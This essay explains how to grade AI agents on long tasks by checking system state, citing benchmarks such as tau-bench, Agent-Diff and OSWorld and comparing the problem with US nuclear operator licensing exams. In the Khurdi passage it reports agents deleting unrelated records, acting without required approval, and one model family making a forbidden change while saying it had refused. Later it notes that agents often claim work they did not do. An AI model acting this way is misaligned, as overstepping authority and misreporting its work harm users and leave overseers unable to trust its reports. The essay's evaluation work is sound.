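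Correcting each model with its own rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the result was almost uninformative. With one judge, the interval for the gap ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from each model's success rate in its own checked sample and uses the judge only to adjust that rate, giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are poor. It put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times the true gap.

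Fiedler recommends reporting t − f for every model, along with the difference between models, before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. Pooling can mislead even when that difference is small. On the mathematics questions, the differences in t − f could have been due to chance and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction still placed Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. A judge can read those exam answers in full, but when it grades agents, its error rates also depend on how candid each agent is about work the judge can't see.

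### Requirements the grader never sees

Long tasks raise f even when the grader correctly judges everything it sees. Suppose the migration has 50 requirements, such as copying each table, preserving access permissions and verifying the backup. If runs meet each requirement 98% of the time, independently of the others, then 36% of runs (0.98⁵⁰) meet all 50. A grader that sees only ten of the requirements, and judges them all correctly, passes 82% of runs (0.98¹⁰). It passes every good run, so t is 100%, but it also passes 71% of the bad ones, so f is 71%.

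| Requirements in the task | Runs that meet them all | Runs passed by a grader that sees ten | Passed runs that are real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 82% | 100% |
| 25 | 60% | 82% | 74% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% | 45% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% | 16% |

As tasks get longer, the score stays the same while the true success rate falls sharply. A developer using this grader would conclude that the agent succeeds just as often on long tasks as on short ones.

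Seeing every requirement helps only if the grader judges each one very accurately. If it wrongly rejects 1% of the requirements that a run has met, again independently, it passes only 61% of runs that meet all 50. Sun and colleagues similarly found that their own verifier recognised fewer of the successful runs as the number of mandatory requirements grew.

The 36% figure depends heavily on failures being independent, which is unlikely in real runs. A full disk can spoil the backup, the log and the last few tables at once, so failures tend to cluster in the same runs. If half the runs were easy and met every requirement, while the other half met each one 96% of the time, the average would still be 98%, but the true success rate would be 56%, and the grader that sees ten requirements would pass 83%. In the most clustered case, each run meets either every requirement or none, so the success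 rate is 98% and checking any single requirement is enough to know the result. At the opposite extreme, every run misses exactly one requirement, with the misses spread evenly across the requirements. No run succeeds, but the grader still passes 80% of them. All of these cases average 98% per requirement, so a developer can't work out the success rate of a long task from how often the agent meets each requirement, and has to count the runs that met them all.

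The calculation also treats the ten visible requirements as typical of the rest. In the migration, the agent can test the customer site as it works, and the company would notice within minutes if the site went down, but a damaged backup gives no such warning. If the agent met each of the 40 hidden requirements 95% of the time instead of 98%, about one run in ten would fully succeed, and the grader would still pass 82% of runs.

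## How is success written as a condition on system state?

Someone has to write the requirements as a test before anyone can count the runs that met all of them. A state check needs a condition that gives the same answer whoever runs it. "The migration went well" is not such a condition, because two engineers could inspect the same servers and disagree about it.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, define success in a way that fits most existing designs. Their system generates test tasks for personal assistants that work with files, email, calendars and notes. Each task has a goal G, and a run that ends in state s succeeds when

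s ∈ S_G

where S_G is the set of all acceptable final states. Most goals allow more than one. The new customer database could number its rows in any order, for instance, and still be correct. The grading program also accepts some set of states, and this set rarely matches S_G exactly. Accepting a state outside S_G produces a false pass, and rejecting one inside it produces a false fail.

### From a judgement to a test

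The first step is to establish the starting state, because a program can identify what an agent changed only by comparing the system before and after the run. Liang and colleagues rebuild each task's environment twice from a clean machine and compare the two copies, including their files, calendars, reminders, notes and email. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran a similar test on simulated business databases and found that only clock times differed between copies. In the migration, the agent is supposed to delete the old database, so the company must save a record of its contents before the run, somewhere the agent can't write.

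The company then sorts everything on its servers into three groups. Some things must change: the new database gains 12,000 records, a backup appears and the old database disappears. Most things must stay the same, such as the invoices on the new server and the list of who may read them. A few may vary, such as the column that records when each customer was copied. Good runs will fail if the company forgets to list a harmless variation, and runs that cause damage will pass if it allows too much to vary.

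Sorting this way exposes gaps in the instruction. The company said that the agent *may* delete the old copy after verifying a backup, so a cautious agent could keep it and fairly claim to have finished. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, with descriptions that make clear everything the grader checks. The company in this example therefore has to decide whether to require deletion. It does, and rewrites the instruction to say so. It also states where to save the backup file, since an agent can't guess which folder the grading program will open.

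The condition must also define which differences to tolerate. A missing customer is never acceptable, but a strict text comparison would treat "10.5" and "10.50" as different amounts and reject a date that the new database stores in another time zone. One solution is to convert the old and new data to a common format and then require them to be identical. This keeps all the allowances in the conversion, where a reviewer can inspect them.

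The program must also read the state at the right moment. Khurdi's software copies the whole database after the agent stops and before the test software deletes the environment. The desktop benchmark *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sometimes saves a file or reopens an application before grading so that the program can retrieve what it needs. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a test that plants marked records and counts a record as permanently lost only if it is still missing or altered after a recovery drill. The test separately records the damage before recovery, because an agent that destroys recoverable data has still been careless.

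Finally, the author has to test the check itself. A reference solution, which is a known correct result, shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts a good run. But a program that accepted everything would also accept the reference solution, so the author needs deliberately wrong solutions too. The researchers who planted marked records also injected known damage into every type of database they used, and required their program to detect it before they tested any agent. Khurdi wrote counterexamples for each of 20 tasks. Xie and colleagues had two people other than a task's writer try to complete it, and spent over 400 hours on four rounds of further checks. Repeated failure by capable agents is another warning sign, since in Anthropic's experience a task that a frontier model fails in every one of many attempts is usually broken.

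### Matching the result of a reference run

One way to define a correct end state is to produce one. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, did this for simulated airline and retail customer service. Their benchmark is the predecessor of tau2-bench, which supplied most of the runs in Advani's study of false success. For each task, an annotator lists the changes that a correct agent would make to the database. After a run, a program compares the agent's database with the one these reference changes produce. The reward is

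r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the two databases are identical, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Each is otherwise 0. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

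This design accepts any route to the reference state, so the agent can look things up in any order and phrase the conversation as it likes, but it rejects every other end state, including equally good ones. That is fair only if the task has a single correct outcome. If the instructions for the simulated customer don't name a payment method, the customer may choose a different one each time, and a correct agent will sometimes end with a database that doesn't match the reference. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and revised the instructions until they saw no ambiguity. They ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times and inspected the ones with low success rates. They still traced four of the 40 failed GPT-4o runs they examined to typos or ambiguities in the instructions. An agent can also fail by finding a better outcome than the annotator did. Anthropic describes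 a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

Writing the reference changes takes fairly little work, because annotators can copy and edit the actions of an earlier agent run. Most of the effort goes into ensuring that each task has only one correct outcome. The tools also have to be correct, since they turn the reference changes into the reference database. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) applies the same design to 1,000 tasks in ten domains, and a second annotator checked each tool's effect on the database.

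Researchers disagree about whether this design detects unintended damage. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, write that *τ-bench* checks only the target state and not whether the agent altered unrelated records. But Yao and colleagues require the final database to be identical to the reference, so any stray change to it should fail the run. The check would still miss damage outside the database and some broken rules. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could register a return without asking the customer for the confirmation the policy requires and still receive full reward.

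This design is still widely used. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that researchers usually report *τ-bench* results from the final database alone. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final state with a reference state in 507 business cases and lists the fields that differ. The comparison catches missing work, duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

Exact comparison doesn't work when the agent has to write prose into the database, because two agents asked to set up an out-of-office message will word it differently and both messages may be fine. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) addresses this in a benchmark of 420 office tasks, 104 of which involve writing free text in Chinese. Its grading program replays the reference actions in a fresh environment and compares the resulting database with the agent's after normalising 24 free-text fields. A language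 model then reads what the agent wrote in those fields. It must reject invented facts, missing values and text that misses the point of the request, but should ignore differences in wording. Liu and colleagues added this step to stop harmless rewording from failing good runs, and to catch runs that had passed although the text never reached the database.

*OfficePrism* scores the response and the database separately, and a run passes only if both are right. Across 124 combinations of model, agent software and tool interface, the median was 74.9% for the response, 82.6% for the database and 67.9% for both. The database score needs careful interpretation because an agent that does nothing passes the database check on tasks that only ask for information. The correct final database for those tasks is the same as the starting one.

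Liu and colleagues also automated much of the task writing. A language model drafts the request, the reference actions and the expected response together, and a program replays the actions to confirm that they run. Human reviewers then cut 852 candidate tasks to 574, from which the researchers selected the final 420. Liu and colleagues point out that a successful replay doesn't show that the reference actions are the only correct way to complete the task, or the best one.

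### Comparing the system before and after

A grader can compare the system's state before and after a run without a complete reference database. Pysklo and colleagues built copies of four workplace services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and wrote 224 tasks for them. Their program saves every table before and after the run, matches rows by their identifying key, and sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified rows. Each task has written assertions about these differences. An assertion specifies a type of change, a table, the values to look for and the expected number of such changes.

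The program then applies what Pysklo and colleagues call a closed-world invariant. Let Δ be the set of changes the agent made. The run passes only if every assertion holds and

every change in Δ is either covered by an assertion or confined to ignored fields

such as the time of the last update. Any other change counts as a side effect and fails the task. The author doesn't need to imagine every way an agent could do damage, because the rule forbids everything that the task doesn't call for.

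One task asks the agent to find two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy, read the other, and tag it if it mentions Argentina. A program that only counted the remaining copies would also pass an agent that deleted the wrong one. An assertion about the change in system state can specify which file should have been deleted.

The design accepts more end states than an exact match does, because an assertion can require a message to contain a phrase without specifying the rest. But it wrongly rejects runs with harmless changes that the test writer didn't foresee, such as a temporary folder the agent left behind. The assertions are short, and Pysklo and colleagues had language models draft many of them for human reviewers to check. The bigger drawback is that the grading program must be able to read every table, so the researchers had to build working replicas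 of commercial services.

Most failed runs leave a task undone without damaging anything else. Khurdi's test separates these from worse failures by counting a wrong result within the agent's authority as a safe failure and an irreversible change outside the task's scope as damage. In one task about service-agreement records, a model from Mistral caused damage in 12 of 16 runs, deleting a record unrelated to the request in nine and modifying one in three. In another task, the agent had to wait for a board's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs. One model family made the forbidden change while saying it had refused, and Khurdi notes that graders working from transcripts would score those runs as safe refusals.

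No model caused damage on every run of the same task. Among the models that Khurdi used for development, when a model sometimes caused damage on a task, a single run of that task was clean 80% of the time. So even with a perfect state check, a company learns little about an agent until it has graded many runs.

### Writing a script for each task

In a single run, an agent might edit a spreadsheet, clear a browser's cookies and change a program's settings, and these changes aren't all recorded in one database. *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a simulated Ubuntu computer, uses a separate grading script for each kind of goal. A "getter" function extracts the relevant item from the final state, such as a saved file or the browser's list of cookies, and an "evaluator" function tests it. The benchmark has 134 different evaluators, and its programmers occasionally needed reverse-engineering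 tools, for example to decrypt account information in the email program Thunderbird.

*WebArena* (2023) uses a similar method for 812 tasks on copies of working websites. A locator retrieves content through a database query, a request to the site's interface or a search of the page, and a program checks it for required keywords. One task is to ask on a forum whether you need a car in New York. The script finds the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". It would therefore reject a valid question worded "Do I need a car in New York?" and accept an off-topic one such as "Is it legal to sleep in a car in NYC?"

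The example shows that scripts can accept wrong results and reject correct ones. A script accepts any state in which the details it checks are right, whatever else has changed. One that tests only whether Amazon's cookies are gone would pass an agent that wiped the whole browser profile. Scripts also reject correct results in a form the author didn't expect. But they can test almost anything a program can read, including results that would be hard to express as changes to database rows.

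Scripts that check system state take a long time to write by hand. Each *OSWorld* script took about two hours to develop and examine, and setting up each starting state took another hour. The whole benchmark took roughly 1,800 hours, or nearly five hours per task. Liang and colleagues reduced this work by having one language model write each task and its verifier while another checked them. An accepted task cost $35 to $40 and took one or two hours, with an average of 2.67 rounds of repair. People still reviewed every accepted task, and this benchmark has only 40 tasks.

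Researchers still write new benchmarks this way. *DevicesWorld* (2026) uses task-specific programs to inspect files and browsers on Linux, messages and contacts on Android, and smart-home device settings. For web tasks, *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, a later release of *WebArena* with audited tasks and deterministic evaluators.

### The migration written out

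The migration needs a mix of these designs. The company can compare the customer records with a saved reference, compare the rest of the new server before and after, and write scripts to check the backup and the customer site. During the rehearsal, simulated customers look up their details but don't change them, so the correct records stay the same.

```
SAVE BEFORE THE RUN, where the agent cannot write
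  ref  = canonical(old.customers)              # 12,000 rows
  keep = digest(all other tables, permissions
                and settings on the new server)

IGNORE
  new.customers.row_id, new.customers.copied_at, new.access_log

READ AFTER THE RUN, once the agent has stopped and lost its access
  got = canonical(new.customers)

  C1  count(got) = 12,000
  C2  digest(got) = digest(ref)
  C3  digest(all other tables, permissions
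             and settings on the new server) = keep
  C4  restore(backup_path) into an empty database succeeds, and
      digest(canonical(restored.customers)) = digest(ref)
  C5  no database on the old server contains a row of ref
  C6  the customer site shows the right details
      for 20 randomly chosen customers

VERDICT
  PASS       if C1 to C6 all hold
  SAFE STOP  if old.customers still matches ref, and C3 and C6 hold
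  FAIL       otherwise, with a list of the conditions that failed
```

A digest, or checksum, is a short code computed from data. If one character of the data changes, the code almost certainly changes too. The function `canonical` removes the ignored columns, puts the others in a fixed order, converts dates and amounts to a common format, and sorts the rows by customer number. It keeps duplicate rows because a customer appearing twice is a fault.

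C4 restores the backup instead of looking at the file, because the incomplete file in the opening example had the right name and date. C5 searches for customer records rather than a database with the old name, because an agent could rename the old database and leave the data in place.

Three end states serve as examples. In the clean migration, everything is correct. In the short backup, the new database is complete but the backup has only 7,400 records, as in the second run of the opening example. In the shuffled copy, the agent copied the customers in 24 pages of 500 without requesting them in a fixed order. The order changed between pages, so 37 customers were copied twice and another 37 were missed. The total is still 12,000, and the backup is sound.

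| Condition | Clean migration | Short backup | Shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: 12,000 records | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| C2: records match the reference | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| C3: everything else unchanged | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| C4: backup restores in full | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| C5: old copy gone | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| C6: site shows 20 customers correctly | Holds | Holds | Probably holds |
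| Verdict | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |

Each faulty run is certain to fail only one condition. Counting records doesn't expose the shuffled copy, and testing the site probably won't either, because a random sample of 20 customers would miss all 37 absent ones about 94% of the time. A simpler script that counted the records, looked for a backup file and loaded the site would probably pass both faulty runs. A grader that required the whole system to match a reference run byte for byte would be too strict, because it would reject a sound backup made with different software.

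These two faults test C2 and C4, and the company needs others for the remaining conditions. Letting an extra staff account edit invoices should violate C3, renaming the old database should violate C5, and pointing the site at an empty database should violate C6. C1 is redundant, because C2 can't hold if the count is wrong, but a wrong count is easier to understand than a mismatched checksum. The company should also have two engineers do the migration correctly with different tools. If either migration fails the check, the specification is probably too strict.

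In the good run from the opening example, the agent restored its backup into a scratch database to test it. If the agent left that database on the new server, C3 would fail, probably wrongly. But the company may want the run to fail in that case, since a forgotten copy of 12,000 customers' details is a privacy risk. If so, the instruction should tell the agent to clean up, and if not, the scratch database belongs on the list of things to ignore.

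The SAFE STOP verdict is based on Khurdi's distinction between failure and damage. An agent that finds the disk full, leaves the old database alone and asks for help has not completed the migration, but it shouldn't receive the same grade as one that destroyed the only good copy. The state can't show why the agent stopped, so an agent that did nothing would also receive this verdict. The company has to read the output to tell the two apart, and shouldn't count either as a success.

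The specification omits the requirements that the site stay up throughout and that the agent verify the backup before deleting the old copy, because both concern what happens during the run. It also omits the instruction to report.

### Goals with no state to test

Many goals can't be written as a condition on system state, because no query can test whether a report is clear or an analysis is sound. Anthropic notes that in research tasks, experts can disagree about whether a summary is comprehensive, and the right answer can change as the sources do. If agents mostly did such work, a method that checks databases and files would cover the less important part of it.

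When only part of a goal has a definite answer, the usual approach is to have a program test that part and a person or language model judge the rest. For a customer refund, Anthropic suggests checking the database to confirm that the refund went through, and giving an LLM judge a scoring guide for empathy and clarity. For research, it suggests separate checks that the sources support the claims, that the answer includes key facts and that the sources are authoritative. A program can test research findings that have an exact answer, such as a company's quarterly revenue.

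This works well for the migration report. The company can ask the agent to fill in a short form saying how many records it copied, whether the backup restores in full and whether the old database is gone. A program can compare each entry with the results of C1 to C5. The judge then only has to decide whether the report is clear to the manager who will read it. It can do that from the text alone, so it needs no access to the servers, and a false sentence about the backup can't mislead it about anything that affects the grade.

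An analysis is harder to split. Suppose the company next asks the agent why customers are leaving. A program can recompute every figure and confirm that the report covers every region. The report could pass these tests and still name the wrong cause, such as complaints to the help desk when a price rise led to both the complaints and the cancellations. The test writer could add the right explanation to the list of required facts, but only if they already knew it. An agent that found a better explanation would then fail, much as Claude Opus 4.5 failed the flight-booking task.

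Splitting also can't resolve disagreement about what counts as good. If two competent analysts would judge the same report differently, there is no agreed set S_G for a program to approximate. Such disagreement is common in office work, as GDPval's expert graders showed. Averaging several opinions gives a steadier score, but that score describes the reviewers' preferences rather than a fact about the work.

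The value of the split therefore depends on how much can go wrong in the judged part. If 80% of analyses pass every programmed test but only half of those are sound, the true success rate is 40%. A judge that then passes 90% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones would produce a score of 52%. The score would be 12 points too high even if the programmed tests were flawless, because the errors are in the part that no program can check.

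## How do examiners in other fields specify a critical task?

Some failures are so serious that good work elsewhere should not offset them. If an agent destroys the old data without a sound backup, the database migration is bad even if the new database is complete and the report is clear. Examiners of human professionals face the same problem, and those who examine nuclear reactor operators in the United States have documented in detail how they handle it.

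The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives applicants for operator licenses a written examination and an operating test. In part of the operating test, a small crew of applicants works in a simulator of the plant's control room. A simulator operator introduces faults on the examiners' instruction, and a scenario usually lasts 60 to 90 minutes. The rules are in the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021, twelfth revision, 2021).

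Under these rules, a critical task is one that the operators must perform correctly to keep the plant and the public safe. It can be a simple action, such as switching off a pump during a small leak, or one that involves several people, such as cooling the reactor rapidly within set limits. Scenario writers identify the critical tasks beforehand and write down the point at which the crew will have failed each one.

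### What makes a task critical

A task counts as critical if it directly restores a safety function, such as cooling the reactor core. It also counts if the emergency procedures require it and the whole response depends on it, or if it prevents a new threat to the plant.

The same action can be critical in one scenario and not in another. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*, a collection of questions and answers for plants and examiners, explains when shutting down the reactor by hand can count as a critical task. It counts, for example, if the reactor should have shut itself down and didn't. If the automatic system works, the task isn't critical, because safety doesn't depend on the operator also pressing the button. The task also isn't critical if the manual controls have failed too and nothing the crew does would help, because it can't distinguish a good crew from a bad one.

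For this reason, authors may consult the lists of critical tasks that reactor owners' groups maintain but can't simply copy them, because those lists assume particular accidents, which may differ from the one in the scenario. A company writing critical tasks for AI agents would have the same problem with a general rule such as "never delete data". In the migration, deleting the old database is part of the job and is dangerous only if the agent does it too early.

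Examiners can't list every serious mistake in advance, so they may also add a critical task after a scenario. They do this when an applicant's action or inaction threatens the plant, even if the crew later regains control. One example is a needless error that would lead the plant to declare a general emergency, its highest emergency class. The added task has to meet the same criteria as the planned ones, so examiners can't treat a mistake as critical just because they disliked it.

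Exam authors still miss tasks that meet the criteria. For the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024), staff audited 14 operating tests from the first two years of the current rules. The critical tasks generally followed the method, but in two cases a scenario guide didn't mark a qualifying task as critical. One was closing off a damaged steam generator, which the emergency procedures require and the response depends on. No applicant had performed it badly, so the omission affected no grades, but it would have mattered if one had.

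### Cue, feedback and a way to succeed

A critical task needs a cue, which is a signal to act. The cue may be an alarm, a meter reading, a message from a colleague or a step in a procedure. It doesn't have to reveal that the action is critical, and applicants must work out for themselves what matters most.

At least one crew member must also receive feedback during the task, showing that the crew's action had an effect or that its inaction is making things worse. This requirement excludes some important work, such as a senior operator's decision about which emergency class an accident belongs to. That decision has a cue, a right answer and a measurable standard, but nothing in the simulator shows the operator whether the choice was correct. The NRC therefore doesn't treat it as a critical task in a scenario, and tests it elsewhere in the examination.

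The crew must have a success path, meaning a way to complete the task with the equipment that still works. The scenario's author has to check this against the scenario's combination of faults, because a pump that would normally solve the problem may itself have failed.

Finally, the task needs a measurable standard, made up of expected actions and boundary conditions. An expected action is one an examiner can watch a person take. The NRC rejects standards such as understanding what a plant response means, or observing that an expected response has occurred, because examiners can't measure them objectively during a scenario.

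The instruction "Check that the backup is good" has the same weakness, because an agent that only listed the directory could describe that as checking. "Restore the backup into an empty database and compare every record" specifies actions that leave traces in a log.

### Where to put the limit

A boundary condition is the measurable limit at which a critical task counts as failed. The NRC illustrates the need for one with an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. The instruction only specifies when the operator should begin to act, so an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have complied.

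The missing part can be written as a comparison of two times:

the crew passes if t_action < t_limit

where t_action is the moment when someone starts the pump and t_limit is the first moment when the pressure drops below the boundary. With no boundary, t_limit never arrives and every crew that eventually starts the pump passes. The NRC suggests that authors ask how someone could fail a task as well as how they could complete it.

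The agency prefers boundaries that mark a real change in the plant's condition. These include the point where a safety function is severely challenged or lost, a safety limit in the plant's licence documents, and the point where the crew would have to switch to a different emergency strategy. A time limit also qualifies if the plant already treats the action as time-critical and the assumptions behind that limit hold in the scenario.

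When none of these is practical, the chief examiner and the plant may agree on a substitute, such as a different meter reading, a reasonable amount of time, or the moment when the crew leaves the procedure that called for the action. In its answers to plants, the NRC adds that the substitute must not be arbitrary. It also explains that a task is critical because safety depends on it, so choosing an alarming number as the limit doesn't make an unimportant task critical.

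*Critical Tasks*, a set of NRC training slides by Tindell, gives examiners two further rules. They should set the limit for "competent applicants, not heroes", and the crew "must be able to fail". A limit that only an exceptionally fast crew could meet would fail people who are fit to run a reactor. But a limit can also be too loose. If a tank would take three hours to drain to the chosen level, a crew could do nothing for an entire 90-minute scenario and the tank would never reach that level. The NRC gives this as a reason to substitute a limit that the plant can reach before the scenario ends.

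### Limits at particular plants

Tindell's slides give examiners several cases to discuss and leave some of the questions open. In one case, the crew can't stop a leak in the reactor's torus, a large ring-shaped tank of water that condenses steam. A steam-driven pump that supplies water to the reactor sends its exhaust steam into the tank. The critical task is to switch the pump off before the tank's water level falls below 9.58 feet.

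The deadline for stopping the pump is a water level of 9.58 feet, but the stated reason for the task mentions 10.75 feet. If the pump runs with less than 10.75 feet of water in the torus, its exhaust steam enters the air space above the water. The measurable standard is only that examiners will be able to see someone press the button that stops the pump. It doesn't include the deadline, and nothing in the case explains why the deadline should be 9.58 feet.

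The two levels are 14 inches apart. Using 10.75 feet as the cue and a lower level as the limit would be sensible, since a crew needs time to respond. If the water fell an inch a minute, the crew would have 14 minutes. But an operator who stopped the pump at 9.6 feet would pass after letting it run for most of that time in the condition the task is supposed to prevent. The author therefore needs either a separate reason for 9.58 feet, such as a point at which the harm becomes serious, or a limit closer to 10.75 feet. The slides prompt examiners to ask for that justification but don't supply one.

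In a second case, two plants set different limits for the same action. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. If one of the generator's tubes bursts, radioactive water leaks into the steam side, and the crew has to isolate the damaged generator from the rest of the plant.

| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 15 minutes | 70 minutes |
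| Clock starts | When a steam dump valve opens unintentionally | When the crew enters the tube-rupture procedure |
| Justification | Criteria for declaring a site area emergency | Assumption in the plant's final safety analysis report |

The two plants' time limits aren't directly comparable because the clocks start at different events, so the first plant's shorter limit doesn't necessarily require faster work. Suppose a crew enters the procedure at 10:00, the valve opens at 10:40, and the crew isolates the generator at 11:00. The crew passes at the second plant, where the time is 60 minutes, but fails at the first, where it is 20. If the valve instead opened at 11:05 and the crew finished at 11:15, the crew would pass at the first plant with a time of 10 minutes and fail at the second with 75.

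Both limits can be reasonable because each comes from a plant-specific document and applies to a particular accident. An examiner who copied "isolate within 15 minutes" into another scenario without the starting event or the reason for the limit would have a number that only looked objective.

In another case, an applicant accidentally causes a station blackout, in which the plant loses its alternating-current power. The plant then starts to cool down automatically, so the examiners can no longer test the critical task they had planned, which was cooling it down. The question in the slides is what the examiners should do, given that the blackout doesn't itself meet the criteria for a new critical task.

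NUREG-1021 requires examiners to determine, immediately after a scenario, whether events invalidated any planned critical task. If they still need to see something that the test requires, they run another scenario, and they prepare a spare one for this purpose. If an applicant's mistake causes a blackout and the plant then cools down without the applicant's help, the applicant shouldn't get credit for the cooldown or lose points for missing it, because there was nothing left to do. The mistake still counts as a deficiency, and the applicant loses more points if it set off an automatic protection system that the applicant should have avoided needing.

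A grader that looked only at the plant's temperature would wrongly record a successful cooldown. The examiners avoid this mistake because they saw who or what caused the cooldown.

### What a missed task costs

A reactor operator applicant who misses one critical task does not automatically fail. Examiners grade applicants in four competencies: diagnosing events, following procedures, operating controls and communicating. Each competency has three rating factors, and an applicant who makes no mistakes scores 3 on each factor. Examiners deduct one point from the relevant factor for an ordinary mistake, two for a significant one and all three for a missed critical task, though communication has a milder scale. They can count a mistake against at most two factors, which must be in different competencies.

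The three factors have nearly equal weights, so the competency grade is close to their average. To pass, the applicant normally needs more than 1.8 in every competency. The arithmetic for operating controls works out as follows:

| Mistakes in the competency | Factor scores | Grade | Above 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | Yes |
| One missed critical task | 0, 3, 3 | About 2.0 | Yes |
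| One missed critical task and one ordinary mistake on another factor | 0, 2, 3 | About 1.7 | No |

An applicant can therefore miss one critical task and still pass, but only with almost no other errors in that competency. An applicant who misses more than one fails the simulator test regardless of the other scores.

An earlier proposal, attached to Tindell's (2019) *Summary of October 15, 2019, Public Meeting with Industry Operator Licensing Representatives*, would have failed an applicant for a single critical error. The adopted rules kept separate scoring for safety but allowed one miss. Which failures are critical and how many to tolerate are therefore separate decisions.

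Applicants also lose points for mistakes that a colleague corrects. If one operator reaches for the wrong control and another stops them, the examiners work out what would have happened without the correction and grade the first operator on that, even though the plant was fine. The NRC is licensing individuals, who may not always have that colleague beside them. Industry representatives at the 2019 meeting objected that applicants might stop correcting one another, which would limit communication within the crew. The NRC staff kept the rule, replying that it was consistent with existing practice.

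The rules are more lenient in the part of the operating test where applicants perform single tasks on their own. An applicant who skips a critical step, notices, and completes it correctly can still pass that task if the delay did not harm the plant. The NRC can allow this because the examiner watched the whole task and knows whether any harm occurred.

### What examiners can read

Examiners have records of what happened, so they do not have to rely on the crew's account. Before the test, they choose which plant measurements the simulator will record and how often. They also have alarm logs, charts and their own notes of who did what and when. If they suspect a mistake, they ask for copies of the records before anyone resets the simulator.

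These records cover the whole scenario, which examiners need in order to judge most boundary conditions. In the torus case, they need to know the water level when somebody pressed the button. They can't infer it from the final level, because the leak may have continued after the pump stopped.

The NRC doesn't allow videotaping of the test. It explains in its answers to plants that, when it set this policy, experience indicated that tapes lacked the detail needed to support a decision about each crew member. Applicants and examiners also found taping intrusive. The NRC instead asks plants to record as many key measurements as possible. These show how the plant responded to an operator's actions, which a video of the operator would not.

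The records are useful only if the simulator is working. Examiners stop the scenario if the simulator produces impossible physics, such as an imbalance of mass or energy, or if unexplained faults cause the crew to depart from the planned scenario. They then have to decide whether the problem affected the applicants or the examiners' ability to grade them.

Examiners ask applicants follow-up questions, usually after the scenario, to clear up an unexpected action or find the cause of a mistake. They write down each question and answer. In the single-task part of the test, an applicant who completes every critical step can still receive an unsatisfactory grade if the answers reveal a severe lack of understanding.

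The plant ended up in the required condition, but the applicant may have got there by luck or by following steps they didn't understand, and might fail next time. System state is therefore not always better evidence than words. The examiner uses the applicant's words to judge whether they understood what they did, which the plant's condition doesn't show. An agent's explanation could serve a similar purpose, but it would be weaker evidence, because agents often report work they haven't done, and a fluent explanation written afterwards may not describe what produced the action.

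### How much judgement remains

These rules were meant to make grading more consistent, and they do so largely by moving judgement to an earlier stage. Someone still has to decide that a task is critical and that 9.58 feet is the right limit, but they decide before seeing who is taking the test, so an examiner who likes an applicant can't quietly move the limit afterwards. Other people can also challenge the reasons for these decisions.

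A weakness of this arrangement is that the plant wants its applicants licensed, yet it may write the test and must agree to any substitute boundary. The chief examiner's approval and the written justification provide some protection against a boundary chosen to help applicants pass. A company that lets an agent's developer propose the critical tasks would need similar protection.

An NRC examiner can also recommend overriding the score, either to fail someone whose mistake had serious safety consequences or to pass someone whose several deficiencies had little or no effect on safety. Either recommendation requires a documented reason and written agreement from the NRC's licensing office. When considering whether to fail someone this way, the NRC may ask the plant for more evidence, including extra simulator runs or an analysis of how much radioactive material the mistake could have released.

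This discretion is reasonable because any list has limits. Fixed boundaries work well when there is a physical threshold and a record of when the plant crossed it, but they work badly for the quality of a diagnosis or the clarity of an order. For these, the examiners answer questions such as whether the applicant prioritised alarms by importance. Replacing all such questions with checks of switch positions would make grading more uniform but ignore much of what makes a good operator.

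There is little evidence that the method improves decisions. The NRC's audit of 14 tests compared the critical tasks with the written rules and found that test writers mostly followed them. It didn't compare the resulting grades with operators' later performance in a plant, or with the grades experienced examiners would have given without fixed boundaries. The audit is evidence that people can apply the method fairly consistently, but not that the method measures the right things.

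Fixing a boundary in advance is most justified where one mistake can do irreversible damage and a record shows when it happened. In the migration, deleting the old database fits these conditions much better than the readability of the report does.

### The backup as a critical task

The specification of the migration's final state left out the rule that the agent must verify the backup before deleting the old copy. In the NRC's format, that rule might look like this:

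```
TASK           Keep the old customer records until a backup
               of them has passed a full test restore

SIGNIFICANCE   If the new copy proves faulty, the company can
               repair it only from the old records or a sound
               backup

CUE            The backup command ends

FEEDBACK       The command's exit message, and the results of
               a test restore

The agent can succeed because the server has room for the backup and a test restore. If space runs out, the agent can keep the old records and ask for help.

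ACTIONS        1. Restore the backup into an empty database
               2. Compare every record with the old database
               3. Delete the old records only if all 12,000
                  match

The boundary is the first command that removes a customer record from the old database. The run fails if actions 1 and 2 had not both succeeded on the same backup file before that command, or if the file had changed since the test.

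JUSTIFICATION  From that moment, the company relies on a backup
               that nobody has shown to work

EVIDENCE       Logs of every restore, comparison and deletion,
               kept where the agent cannot write
```

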